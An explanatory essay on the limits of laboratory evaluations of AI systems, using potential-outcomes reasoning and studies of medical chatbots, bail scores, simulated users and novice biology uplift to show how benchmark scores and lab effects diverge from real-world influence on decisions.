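# What laboratory tests of AI systems can and cannot show about their influence on human decisions

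## What is a laboratory evaluation, and what does it mean for an AI system to influence a decision?

A laboratory evaluation of an AI system is any test run under conditions the tester controls, outside the setting where people use the system. The term includes tests done without a physical laboratory, such as a script that sends ten thousand exam questions to a chatbot, or a web survey in which volunteers decide invented medical cases with a chatbot's help.

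Many of the systems tested are decision support systems, which give a person a recommendation, a score or a warning and leave the decision to that person. Examples include programs that mark suspicious spots on X-rays and tools that estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date. Chatbots that run on large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more text) play the same role when someone asks whether to see a doctor. All these systems affect the world mostly by changing what the person using them does.

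### Kinds of evaluation, from the furthest to the closest

Model-only tests, which score a system's output with no human user involved, are the furthest from real use. Some are capability evaluations, which test what a system can do when prompted. These are usually benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which let developers rank many systems on the same scale. Others are safety evaluations, which check whether a system produces harmful results or could help someone produce them. One common form is red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to elicit output that the developer has forbidden. Some tests belong to both categories, such as a test of whether a model can write working attack code.

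*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews which found that most safety evaluations score single responses to prompts that researchers wrote. Evaluations that do involve people or longer conversations tend to assume that the user has bad intentions. Testers can lengthen the conversation cheaply with a simulated user, which is a language model that plays the human user. This reveals behaviour that appears only after several turns, but it is still a model-only test because no person decides anything.

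In a human-participant experiment, people make decisions with and without the system, usually on invented or past cases. Radiologists might read old scans, half of them with the software's markings. The experimenter chooses who sees the advice and, for past cases, often knows the right answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks, which score outputs against a fixed test set, from randomised trials, which assign people by chance to have AI access or not and measure what changes in their behaviour, performance or wellbeing.

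A field trial keeps the random assignment but studies decisions with real consequences, made in real work or daily life. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "field testing" differently, for tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use an AI system over several sessions in a simulated environment, under semi-controlled conditions. Such a test is much richer than a benchmark, but it is still a laboratory evaluation in the sense used here, because the evaluators control the setting.

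The last method is observation after release, where researchers assign nothing and study traces of ordinary use, such as chat logs or hospital records. Ibrahim and colleagues rate chat logs above every other source for realism and scale, and cite work from 2025 that paired millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the same users. They also note that companies hold most of the data, the privacy problems are serious, and researchers can rarely establish causes from logs alone. The order from furthest to closest to real use is not a ranking by quality, because each step closer tends to reduce the researcher's control.

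### The chain from output to outcome

For example, a hospital might use a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program flags a patient (the output). A doctor may or may not see the flag (exposure). If she does, she may act on it or dismiss it as another false alarm (uptake). If she acts on it, she might order antibiotics that night instead of waiting for the morning's blood results (the decision). The patient may recover sooner because of the antibiotics, or might have recovered just as soon without them (the outcome).

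Health informatics researchers have long used a similar sequence, the information value chain. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a systematic review, describes it for electronic records: a clinician opens the record, retrieves information, makes a decision and starts a process such as ordering a test, and only then can a patient's outcome change. Each step depends on the one before, and none is guaranteed. For example, *A Scalable Service to Improve Health Care Quality*, a proposal for a trial of emailed performance feedback to clinicians, notes that some recipients never open the email and some who read it do not act on it. Coiera (2019), in *The Last Mile*, applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that success at an early stage is necessary for an effect on patients but does not guarantee one.

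Suppose, for illustration, that the sepsis program correctly flags 90 of every 100 patients who are developing the condition. Doctors see 80 per cent of those flags in time and act on half of the ones they see. The program then prompts action for 36 of the 100 patients (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), although its test score is 90 per cent. Its actual effect is smaller still, because doctors would have treated some of those 36 patients just as early without it.

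The kinds of evaluation cover different stretches of this chain.

| | Output | Exposure | Uptake | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-only test | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Human-participant experiment | Yes | Fixed by the tester | Yes | Yes, on invented or past cases | Rarely |
| Field trial | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | If follow-up is long enough |
| Observation after release | Yes | In part | In part | In part | Sometimes, but without a randomised comparison |

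The loss in the second row is easy to miss. The experimenter normally puts the advice in front of participants, so the experiment cannot show how often a busy person would have looked at it.

Radiology offers a rough count of where research effort goes. Since 1991 the field has had a six-level scale for judging diagnostic tools, which physicians credit to Fryback and Thornbury. Levels 1 and 2 cover the tool's output, meaning its technical performance and stand-alone accuracy. Level 3 covers whether the tool changes a radiologist's diagnosis, level 4 whether it changes treatment, level 5 what happens to patients, and level 6 the costs and benefits to society. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) applied an adapted version of this scale to the published evidence on 173 AI products certified for sale in Europe. Of the 421 papers it added to an earlier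 review, 57 per cent tested stand-alone accuracy and about 24 per cent reached level 3 or higher. Of the 173 products, 31 per cent had at least one paper at level 3 or higher and 34 per cent had no peer-reviewed paper. The data stop in March 2023, and the paper mentions two large breast-screening studies that came out later. But the share of higher-level papers had been flat since 2020, while the total number of papers grew.

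### Defining influence

From here on, "influence" means the difference between what a person decides with the system and what the same person would have decided without it. Influence can make decisions better or worse.

The definition is easier to handle in symbols. Let D stand for the decision on one case, say a loan application, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. D(1) is the decision on that case if the officer has the system, and D(0) is the decision on the same case if she does not. (The number in brackets marks the presence of the system and has nothing to do with whether the answer is yes.) The influence on that case is D(1) − D(0). It equals 1 if the system turned a refusal into an approval, −1 if it turned an approval into a refusal, and 0 if it made no difference. Influence over many cases is the average:

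average influence = E[D(1) − D(0)]

where E means the average over all the cases in question.

Now suppose a loan officer would approve 40 of 100 applications alone and 55 of the same 100 with the system. The average influence is 0.15, or 15 extra approvals per hundred. One way to arrive at those totals looks like this:

| | Approved with the system | Refused with the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
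| Approved alone | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Refused alone | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Here the system turned 20 refusals into approvals and 5 approvals into refusals. It changed 25 decisions, but the net figure of 15 leaves out ten of them. Other tables would fit the same totals, so the net figure doesn't show how many applicants lost an approval. If the system only ever pushed towards approval, it changed exactly 15 decisions. At most, it could have reversed all 40 of the officer's approvals and turned 55 of her 60 refusals into approvals, changing 95 decisions out of 100.

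### Why nobody sees both decisions, and what random assignment does about it

Nobody can fill in the four inner cells of that table by observation, because the officer decides a given application either with the system or without it, and the other decision never happens. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, which the textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference* credits to Rubin (1974) and Holland (1986). The chapter gives the example of a patient called Joyce, who would live another four years with the standard treatment but would be killed within a year by the new surgery. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors observe only the first outcome.

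Asking the officer to decide the same file twice only partly solves the problem. Some experiments collect an officer's answer before the advice and again after it, but by then she has already committed herself to her first answer, which she would not have done at work.

A worse method is to compare cases where the officer chose to use the system with cases where she did not. If she uses it mainly for doubtful applications, more of the assisted cases will end in refusal even if the system has no effect on her decisions.

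The usual remedy is to assign the system to cases at random. With enough cases, this spreads doubtful files, rushed afternoons and all other differences about evenly across the two groups. The approval rates in the assisted and unassisted groups then estimate what the rates would be if every case had the system and if none did. The difference between them estimates the system's average influence, even though no single case is seen both ways. In the loan example, such a trial would recover the totals, 55 and 40 per hundred, but not the inner cells, so without further assumptions it could not distinguish 15 changed decisions from 95.

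Random assignment also works only if the two piles stay separate. An officer who learns the system's rules of thumb from the assisted files may start applying them to the unassisted ones, which would shrink the measured difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists a more direct version of this problem, in which people in the group without AI secretly use a chatbot.

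*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) applies this notation to a field trial that began in Dane County, Wisconsin, in 2017. The system was the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points score based on criminal history and age, which comes with a recommendation on bail. A judge saw it in an essentially random half of 1,891 first hearings. The judge required cash bail in 243 of the 948 cases with the score (25.6 per cent) and 238 of the 943 without it (25.2 per cent), so the score's estimated average influence on that decision was less than half a percentage point. The paper also reports suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. These opposite shifts would partly cancel in the average, much as the loan officer's reversals do.

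### Construct, external and ecological validity

A sound estimate can still be of the wrong thing, or hold only in the setting where the researcher made it. Methodologists treat both as problems of validity.

Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is named for. For example, a safety test might count manipulative phrases in a chatbot's replies and report the count as a "manipulation score". Ibrahim and colleagues point out that finding manipulative language in a reply does not show whether it influenced the user's decision. They do accept a count of a model's behaviour as a cheaper proxy for an effect on users, once experiments with people have established that the behaviour produces that effect.

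External validity is whether a result holds for people, systems, outcomes and settings other than those studied. For example, a trial might find that a program helps newly hired loan officers at one bank, but experienced officers at another bank, using next year's version of the program, may respond quite differently. Because AI systems change quickly, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating any single study as information about one configuration.

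Ecological validity is how closely the conditions of a study resemble those of the real decision. It is low when a volunteer judges ten tidy one-page loan applications on a screen, with no queue, no applicant across the desk and no responsibility for the loss if a borrower defaults, because few loan officers work under those conditions. A study can have high ecological validity but low external validity, which is how well its result holds in other settings. For example, a trial inside one working branch is very realistic, but its result may not hold in another branch across town.

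### Influence is not benefit

Influence, as defined here, does not measure whether the decisions were good. The average influence is 0.15 whether 18 of the loan officer's 20 new borrowers repay, in which case the system has probably helped the bank and the borrowers, or 16 of them default, in which case it has done harm. A system can also improve decisions when its average influence is zero. If it turned ten bad approvals into refusals and ten bad refusals into approvals, it would improve 20 decisions without changing the total number of approvals.

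Decision theorists define the value of a piece of information as the expected value of the course of action taken because of it, minus the expected value of carrying on as before. *The medium, the message and the measure*, a review of telehealth, points out that this value is zero when the information changes nothing. So apart from any time or money it saves, an AI system has to change some decisions to be of value. But even an accurate system that changes decisions may not improve outcomes. Coiera gives the example of software that reads thyroid scans for cancer as well as specialists do. Doctors already find and treat too many harmless thyroid cancers, so a tool that leads them to find more could leave patients no better off.

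Imai and colleagues say that their average effect does not show whether the score helped the judge make better decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the same score, addresses that question directly. Imai and colleagues approached it by dividing arrested people according to what they would do under each decision. A case is "safe" if the person would commit no new crime whether released or detained, and "preventable" if the person would commit one only if released. A helpful score should make the judge more lenient in safe cases and stricter in preventable ones. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, so Imai and colleagues estimated it from the recorded features of each case, assuming that those features captured everything relevant the judge knew. They doubted this assumption, since a defence lawyer might tell the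 judge about a job or a family that was not in the data, so they also checked how much the results would change if it failed.

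## What can a laboratory evaluation establish?

In a laboratory evaluation, unlike in the bail study, testers rarely have to estimate which decisions were right, because they can choose cases with known answers. How much the evaluation proves depends on the claim it is used to support.

A laboratory evaluation can provide strong evidence that an effect is possible, for example that a chatbot's wrong suggestion can lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. It can also provide strong evidence for a more demanding claim about the size of the effect under stated conditions, for example that wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points with a particular model, group of doctors and set of cases. It provides only weak evidence for the most demanding claim, which is how often the effect will happen in use, such as how many patients a hospital will misdiagnose each year because of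 the chatbot. That frequency depends on things the tester does not observe, such as how often the chatbot is wrong about that hospital's patients and how often its doctors consult it.

### An experiment with 68 medical students

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that supports claims of the first two kinds. In early 2025 the researchers asked 68 students at Marburg University in Germany to diagnose three written cases of rheumatic disease, a group of disorders that mostly affect the joints. All the students could use books and websites, but only half could use a language model, ChatGPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without it. The model's own first suggestion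 was correct in 71.6 per cent of cases.

The 45-point gap overstates the model's effect. Students in the ChatGPT group answered each case before and after using the model, while the others answered only once, so some of the gain may come from a second look. The ChatGPT group also started ahead. The published figures for confidence and overconfidence imply that about 46 per cent of its first answers were correct, so roughly 14 of the 45 points existed before anyone used the model, and the group gained about 31 points between its first and second answers. Chance can produce such a head start when each group has 34 people.

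The average also hides a case in which the model's advice made the students less accurate. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and 25 of the 34 students in the ChatGPT group diagnosed her correctly on their own. The model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. After the students saw its advice, only 18 were correct, and 13 chose the juvenile disease, which just one had chosen before. Two students asked the model about the age limit for that disease and kept their correct answers. Across the three cases, the group's average confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10, but students' confidence no longer predicted who was right.

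So the trial shows that a language model can improve students' diagnoses and can also talk them out of correct ones. It also gives a size, about 31 points, for this model, these students and these cases, with staff making sure that everyone entered the full case using a standard prompt. It can't show how often doctors or students would gain or lose in practice, and some arithmetic makes the reason plain. In the other two cases taken together, correct answers rose by about 57 points. (The paper's figures for one of them repeat the overall result, apparently by mistake, so this number comes from the totals.) In the arthritis case they fell by about 21. If q is the share of cases that resemble the arthritis one, then

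average change = 57 × (1 − q) − 21 × q

The change is +31 points when q is one third, as in the experiment, and +18 when q is one half. The benefit disappears when q reaches about 73 per cent. The researchers set q when they chose the cases, but in a clinic it depends on which patients come in and which of them the current model gets wrong.

### What the tester's control buys

Random assignment serves the same purpose in a laboratory as in a field trial, but in a laboratory it is easier to keep participants to their assigned condition. In Marburg, a coordinator asked the unassisted students which resources they planned to use and made sure that they avoided language models. A hospital would struggle to monitor its staff that closely for a year.

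Researchers can tell good influence from bad when the correct answers are known. The Marburg cases came from teaching material, and two rheumatologists graded the diagnoses without knowing which group had produced them. With real patients, the correct answer may take months to emerge, partly because rheumatic diseases are hard to diagnose. However, published teaching cases may be in the model's training data, and Roemer and colleagues could not rule this out.

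A fixed set of cases also lets researchers repeat the test on another system. An earlier trial had used the same three Marburg cases to test Ada, a diagnostic app, which did not significantly improve students' accuracy. The students were different, so the comparison is rough, but it takes little work. Researchers can also repeat the test on successive versions of a model. The Marburg result applies to a 2024 model, but a researcher could run the same protocol on a current one within weeks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends holding the version fixed during a study, which is much simpler in a short experiment than in a long trial, when the supplier may replace the model.

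In *Improving the impact of AI in practice*, Wyatt (2024), a professor of digital healthcare, argues for tests of simulated decisions largely because they are cheap. Wyatt thinks that most developers see a full randomised trial as the only step after checking a model's accuracy. Before that trial can start, the developer has to connect the system to the hospital's patient records, match clinical codes and pass security checks. If the trial then finds no effect, the cause may be something as small as the wording of the advice.

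Wyatt instead proposes having clinicians read a short case, answer questions about it, and answer again after seeing the system's output. The developer can test several wordings or layouts with the clinicians and ask what they think of the advice. Researchers can mock up the advice by hand before the software exists. A developer can therefore drop a hopeless design early, and use the measured effect to calculate how many people a real trial needs.

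This last use needs care, because a developer who trusts an inflated laboratory figure could pay for a trial that is too small to be likely to detect the real effect. Suppose unassisted doctors are right half the time, and the laboratory test leads the developer to expect 70 per cent with the system. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 90 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement. If the real improvement at work is only 10 points, the trial needs about 385 per group, and one with 90 would have little better than a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Wyatt's argument is stronger for choosing between designs than for predicting the size of the effect on a ward.

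Researchers can also study dangerous behaviour in a laboratory. They can give volunteers wrong medical advice about invented patients, which no hospital would allow with real ones. They can also check whether a model will help with a crime before the public has access to it, as long as they have properly sealed off the test environment. One clear failure shows that the behaviour can happen, but a run of safe results does not rule it out. If a model behaves safely in 1,000 independent test conversations, its true failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a service that handled a million similar conversations a day could have about 3,000 failures daily. Users may well also behave in ways that the testers did not try.

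### Mook's defence, and what laboratories change

In a 1983 article in *American Psychologist*, Douglas Mook objected to critics who dismissed studies because the setting was contrived or the volunteers were unrepresentative. He wrote that researchers often do not mean to generalise to real life. An experiment may instead test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or show that something can occur even if it rarely does. An artificial setting can even strengthen a finding. If volunteers follow an anonymous program's advice after hearing that it is often wrong, the advice must have a fairly strong influence, since they had so little reason to trust it.

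Mook's defence applies to claims about what can happen. A hospital manager who reads "31 points" and expects 31 points on the ward is generalising from the laboratory result, whether or not the researchers did, so the defence does not apply to her expectation.

The economists Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, took up this problem. They agree that generalising may not matter in a pure test of theory. Their concern is with using laboratory results to describe markets, and in particular with games in which volunteers share money with strangers far more generously than most people do in everyday trade. Besides money, they argue, behaviour in these games depends on moral considerations, on how closely others are watching, on the context, on who volunteers and on how much is at stake. They put the main idea in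 a simple equation for the satisfaction U that a person gets from an action a:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the satisfaction from the money, and M is the moral satisfaction or discomfort. The stakes v affect both, while social norms n and scrutiny s affect only M. An experimenter who watches closely raises s, so people become more likely to choose the action that looks good.

List had tested this with sports card dealers. In a laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although nothing obliged them to. He then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. At the show, the link between price and quality almost vanished unless a dealer had a reputation to protect, for instance because the buyer might return and could have the card's quality checked.

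It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI advice. In Levitt and List's model, scrutiny affects choices only through the moral term, M, and choosing a diagnosis is less of a moral choice than deciding whether to cheat a customer. Their point about volunteers applies more directly. Roemer and colleagues recruited partly through seminars on digital medicine, and 65 of their 68 students had used language models before. Such students may be quicker than an average doctor to accept a model's advice, or better at spotting its mistakes.

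Levitt and List argue that researchers can still learn something from a laboratory result that doesn't transfer directly to other settings, if they know in which direction the laboratory changes behaviour and roughly by how much.

### How well laboratory effects have matched field effects

Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, examined how closely laboratory results match field results across psychology. He collected 82 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones) that gave separate results for laboratory and field research, or at least for less and more realistic conditions. He then calculated the correlation across the resulting 217 pairs of effects, where 1 would mean that laboratory effects predicted field effects perfectly and 0 that they did not predict them at all.

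| | Pairs of effects | Correlation between laboratory and field | Effects that reversed direction in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without one outlier | 216 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial-organisational psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 3% |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 26% |
| Small laboratory effects | 112 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium laboratory effects | 66 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large laboratory effects | 38 | 0.83 | 3% |

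An earlier study with 38 pairs had found a correlation of 0.73, and many researchers cited it as proof that laboratory findings generalise. Mitchell showed that the high overall correlation depends heavily on results from industrial-organisational psychology, which studies people at work. Without those results, the correlation falls to 0.55.

A match near 0.89 is probably too much to expect for AI advice at work, even if it counts as a topic in that field. The field's laboratory studies of performance evaluation predicted results outside the laboratory less well than its studies of other topics did, and rating employees is closer than those other topics to what a doctor or loan officer does with a case. None of the comparisons involved advice from AI. Each effect was also an average over many studies, so a single experiment with three cases should be a poorer guide than the table suggests.

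Laboratory effects can also correlate highly with field effects but differ greatly from them in size. On average, field effects were almost exactly as large as laboratory effects, but the differences between paired laboratory and field effects had a standard deviation of 0.18, about as large as the average effect of 0.17.

### Is a laboratory result an upper bound?

People often treat a laboratory result as a ceiling. Volunteers give the system their full attention and researchers set it up to perform at its best, so the reasoning goes that its influence in ordinary use can only be smaller. Mitchell's averages give no general support to this, since effects in psychology did not shrink overall when researchers left the laboratory. For AI advice, it helps to write down what the assumption requires:

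influence at work = e × k × L

In the laboratory, everyone sees the advice, and L is its measured influence. In real use, a person looks at the advice in a share e of cases, and when she does, it moves her k times as strongly as it moved the volunteers. The influence in real use is therefore L × e × k, so the laboratory figure is an upper bound only if e × k is at most 1. If a doctor looks at the advice in half her cases, it would have to move her more than twice as strongly as it moved the volunteers for its real influence to exceed the laboratory figure.

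The bound is plausible when the experiment pushed k close to its maximum. This happens when volunteers have nothing to do but read the advice, or when researchers prompt a system to have the strongest effect it can, for example by instructing a chatbot to be as persuasive as possible. Outside the laboratory, people can also ask a colleague, which usually weakens the influence of any single source of advice.

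Other conditions can raise k well above 1. Someone who has seen a tool be right for months may stop checking it, whereas a volunteer has used it for only an hour. An employer can put its authority behind the advice, for example by requiring a written reason whenever a nurse overrides it. Heavy workload has opposing effects on k, since a rushed doctor is less likely to open the advice but also less likely to question what she reads.

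Levitt and List found reasons to expect laboratory experiments in their own field to err in both directions. If mainly generous people volunteer, sharing games give an upper bound on generosity in the wider population. But the games may understate generosity among friends and family, whom experimenters usually leave out. They may also miss the influence of businesses that profit from people's habits, as health clubs do through their fee structures. An AI company can likewise adjust its product until users rely on it more, which a one-off experiment would not capture.

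Even when a laboratory result is a reasonable upper limit on an AI system's benefit, it may not be an upper limit on its harm. The Marburg staff made sure that ChatGPT received every detail of each case, so the 31-point gain may be close to the most that those students could have got from that model on those cases. But the 21-point loss on the arthritis case could be larger in practice. Two students avoided the error because they had time to ask about an age limit, and a doctor with a full waiting room might not ask.

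## Does a model's test score predict what people decide with its help?

Unlike the Marburg students, who had a standard prompt, someone at home with a sudden headache must work out alone what to type and how to interpret the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much of a model's accuracy remains after those two steps.

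### Ten scenarios, with and without a chatbot

Three doctors wrote ten short accounts of illness, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The accounts included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so readers had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised them until they agreed on the right response to each: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering in each case.

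Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read one or two of these accounts as if the symptoms were their own. They chose one of the five options and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. Bean and colleagues also gave the accounts directly to the models and asked them the same two questions.

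| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Person using the model named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person using the model chose the right care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which means it did so in at most 48 per cent of answers. On the choice of care, none of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group. About 43 per cent of all choices were right, compared with the 20 per cent expected from blind guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have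 missed a difference of about five percentage points in either direction, but it found no evidence that the chatbots helped people choose care better than their usual sources did.

The drop from 95 per cent to under 35 per cent probably exaggerates how much worse people did with the models than the models did alone. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so if the models listed more when they answered alone, they had more chances to be marked correct. The choice of care is a fairer comparison, because both the models and the participants had to pick one option. The models alone averaged 56.3 per cent on that choice, at least 12 points more than the people using them.

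Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it" (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). The volunteers were also in a laboratory evaluation, although the article describes a drop between the lab and real-world conditions. They were given their symptoms in writing, whereas a patient has to notice them first, and they had no reason to be frightened. Studies in Kenyan clinics, covered later, followed real consultations.

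### Where the right answers went

The conversations show two separate losses. A relevant condition came up in 65.7 per cent of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0 per cent with Llama 3 and 73.2 per cent with Command R+, or about 69 per cent on average. So the share of cases with a relevant condition fell in two steps:

95% (model alone) → 69% (in the conversation) → under 35% (in the person's answer)

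The drop was about 26 points at the first step and at least 34 at the second. These are net figures, because some people will have named a correct condition that the chatbot never mentioned.

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users gave more information later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Some users asked only narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model away from other explanations.

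The models also made mistakes they had not made with the full text. In two conversations the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In another it recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line to someone in Britain. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

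The second loss happened after the model replied. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0 per cent of those were correct. Of the conditions people then put in their answers, 38.7 per cent were correct. Picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random would have done almost as well. The models had left the choice to users, who had no medical training.

The Marburg results fit this account. With complete prompts, the assisted students in Roemer and colleagues' study did slightly better than the model's own first suggestion. The students also knew some medicine, so the prompts don't fully explain their performance.

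### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two common substitutes for testing with people could have predicted these results. One was MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They picked the 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios and compared each model's score on them with the results of the people who had used that model.

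The models' scores on the MedQA exam were higher than their users' scores for naming conditions in all 30 pairings of model and scenario, and higher than the users' scores for choosing care in 26. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' scores, so a developer could not estimate how users would do by subtracting a fixed amount. In several pairings, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam while its users scored below 20. An exam question gives the relevant facts in technical language with a short list of possible answers, whereas the volunteers had to supply the facts themselves and then recognise the right answer. MedQA may measure medical knowledge well, but it lacks construct validity as a measure of how much a model helps the public.

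The other substitute was a simulated user. GPT-4o played the patient, with instructions to act as someone without medical knowledge and to consult one of the three models before answering. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right care 57.3 per cent of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time. Their score for choosing the right care was nearly the same as the models' score alone (56.3 per cent).

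The simulated patients were also much more uniform than people. In 26 of the 30 pairings, the ten runs either all chose the right care or all chose the wrong care. The simulated patients didn't even predict well which scenarios people would find hard. When they scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher at choosing care, with margins of error about as large as the estimates. There was no relationship between simulated patients' and real people's scores at naming conditions.

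The simulation used a 2024 model and one set of instructions, so a newer model or different instructions might do better. Two studies from 2026 tested this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests and a language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in 165 tasks. The study scored resemblance to people from 0 to 100 by averaging four measures of behaviour, one of how often the agent succeeded and one of how the customer rated the agent. The best simulated user, which ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

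The simulated customers tended to give all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they changed course quietly, while people complained. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", because the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. In the medical conversations, by contrast, about half of the sampled users left something important out of their first message. More capable models were not reliably better at playing the customer, so progress in AI alone may not fix this problem.

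In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers can both underestimate and overestimate how often people succeed with an AI agent's help. With GPT-4o as the agent throughout, changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. The researchers then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the shopping tasks, chosen so that simulated customers succeeded in half of all attempts. Americans succeeded in 45.2 per cent of attempts overall, but the gaps were larger within groups of tasks. They succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where simulated customers always failed, and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where simulated customers succeeded 60 per cent of the time. Chance may explain part of the first gap, since a task entered the hardest group by failing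 just five runs, but it less easily explains the second.

How well the simulation matched real users also depended on who they were. White speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time, and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English 39.4 per cent. The simulation gave a good estimate for the first group but overestimated the second group's success.

Simulated users may still be good enough for ranking systems. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier project, SimulatorArena, where simulated users ranked AI assistants in much the same order as people did, though only for maths tutoring and writing documents. Training against simulated users is riskier. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers trained an assistant on conversations with a model that role-played a user. The assistant's scores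 with that simulated user rose, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6 per cent of the time.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

People also rely heavily on benchmarks to judge whether AI could help inexperienced people do dangerous biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with high benchmark scores help novices with practical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked on practical tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them had internet access, and a random half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which the researchers had chosen for their high scores on biology benchmarks.

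Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters and with models more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. With so few successes, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

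The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect. People with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. After seeing the results, the researchers also designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that models improved performance on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit fits the data better than no benefit or a very large one. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected a bigger effect, predicting success rates of 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without.

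Models from the same period greatly improved novices' accuracy on written biology problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (2.63 to 6.87), although the study had just 57 participants. The two findings are compatible, because a person can get a written answer right without being able to carry it out. Even on the written problems, the models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them.

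Hong and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. People who used the models more did no better on the one task with enough successes to check. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to rate them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

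Newer models might do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### What a safety grade leaves out

In most safety tests, a human or automatic grader checks each reply against criteria such as whether it is toxic or helps with a crime. This works when the harm is in the text itself. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that instructions for something illegal are a problem whoever reads them, so classifying the reply is enough.

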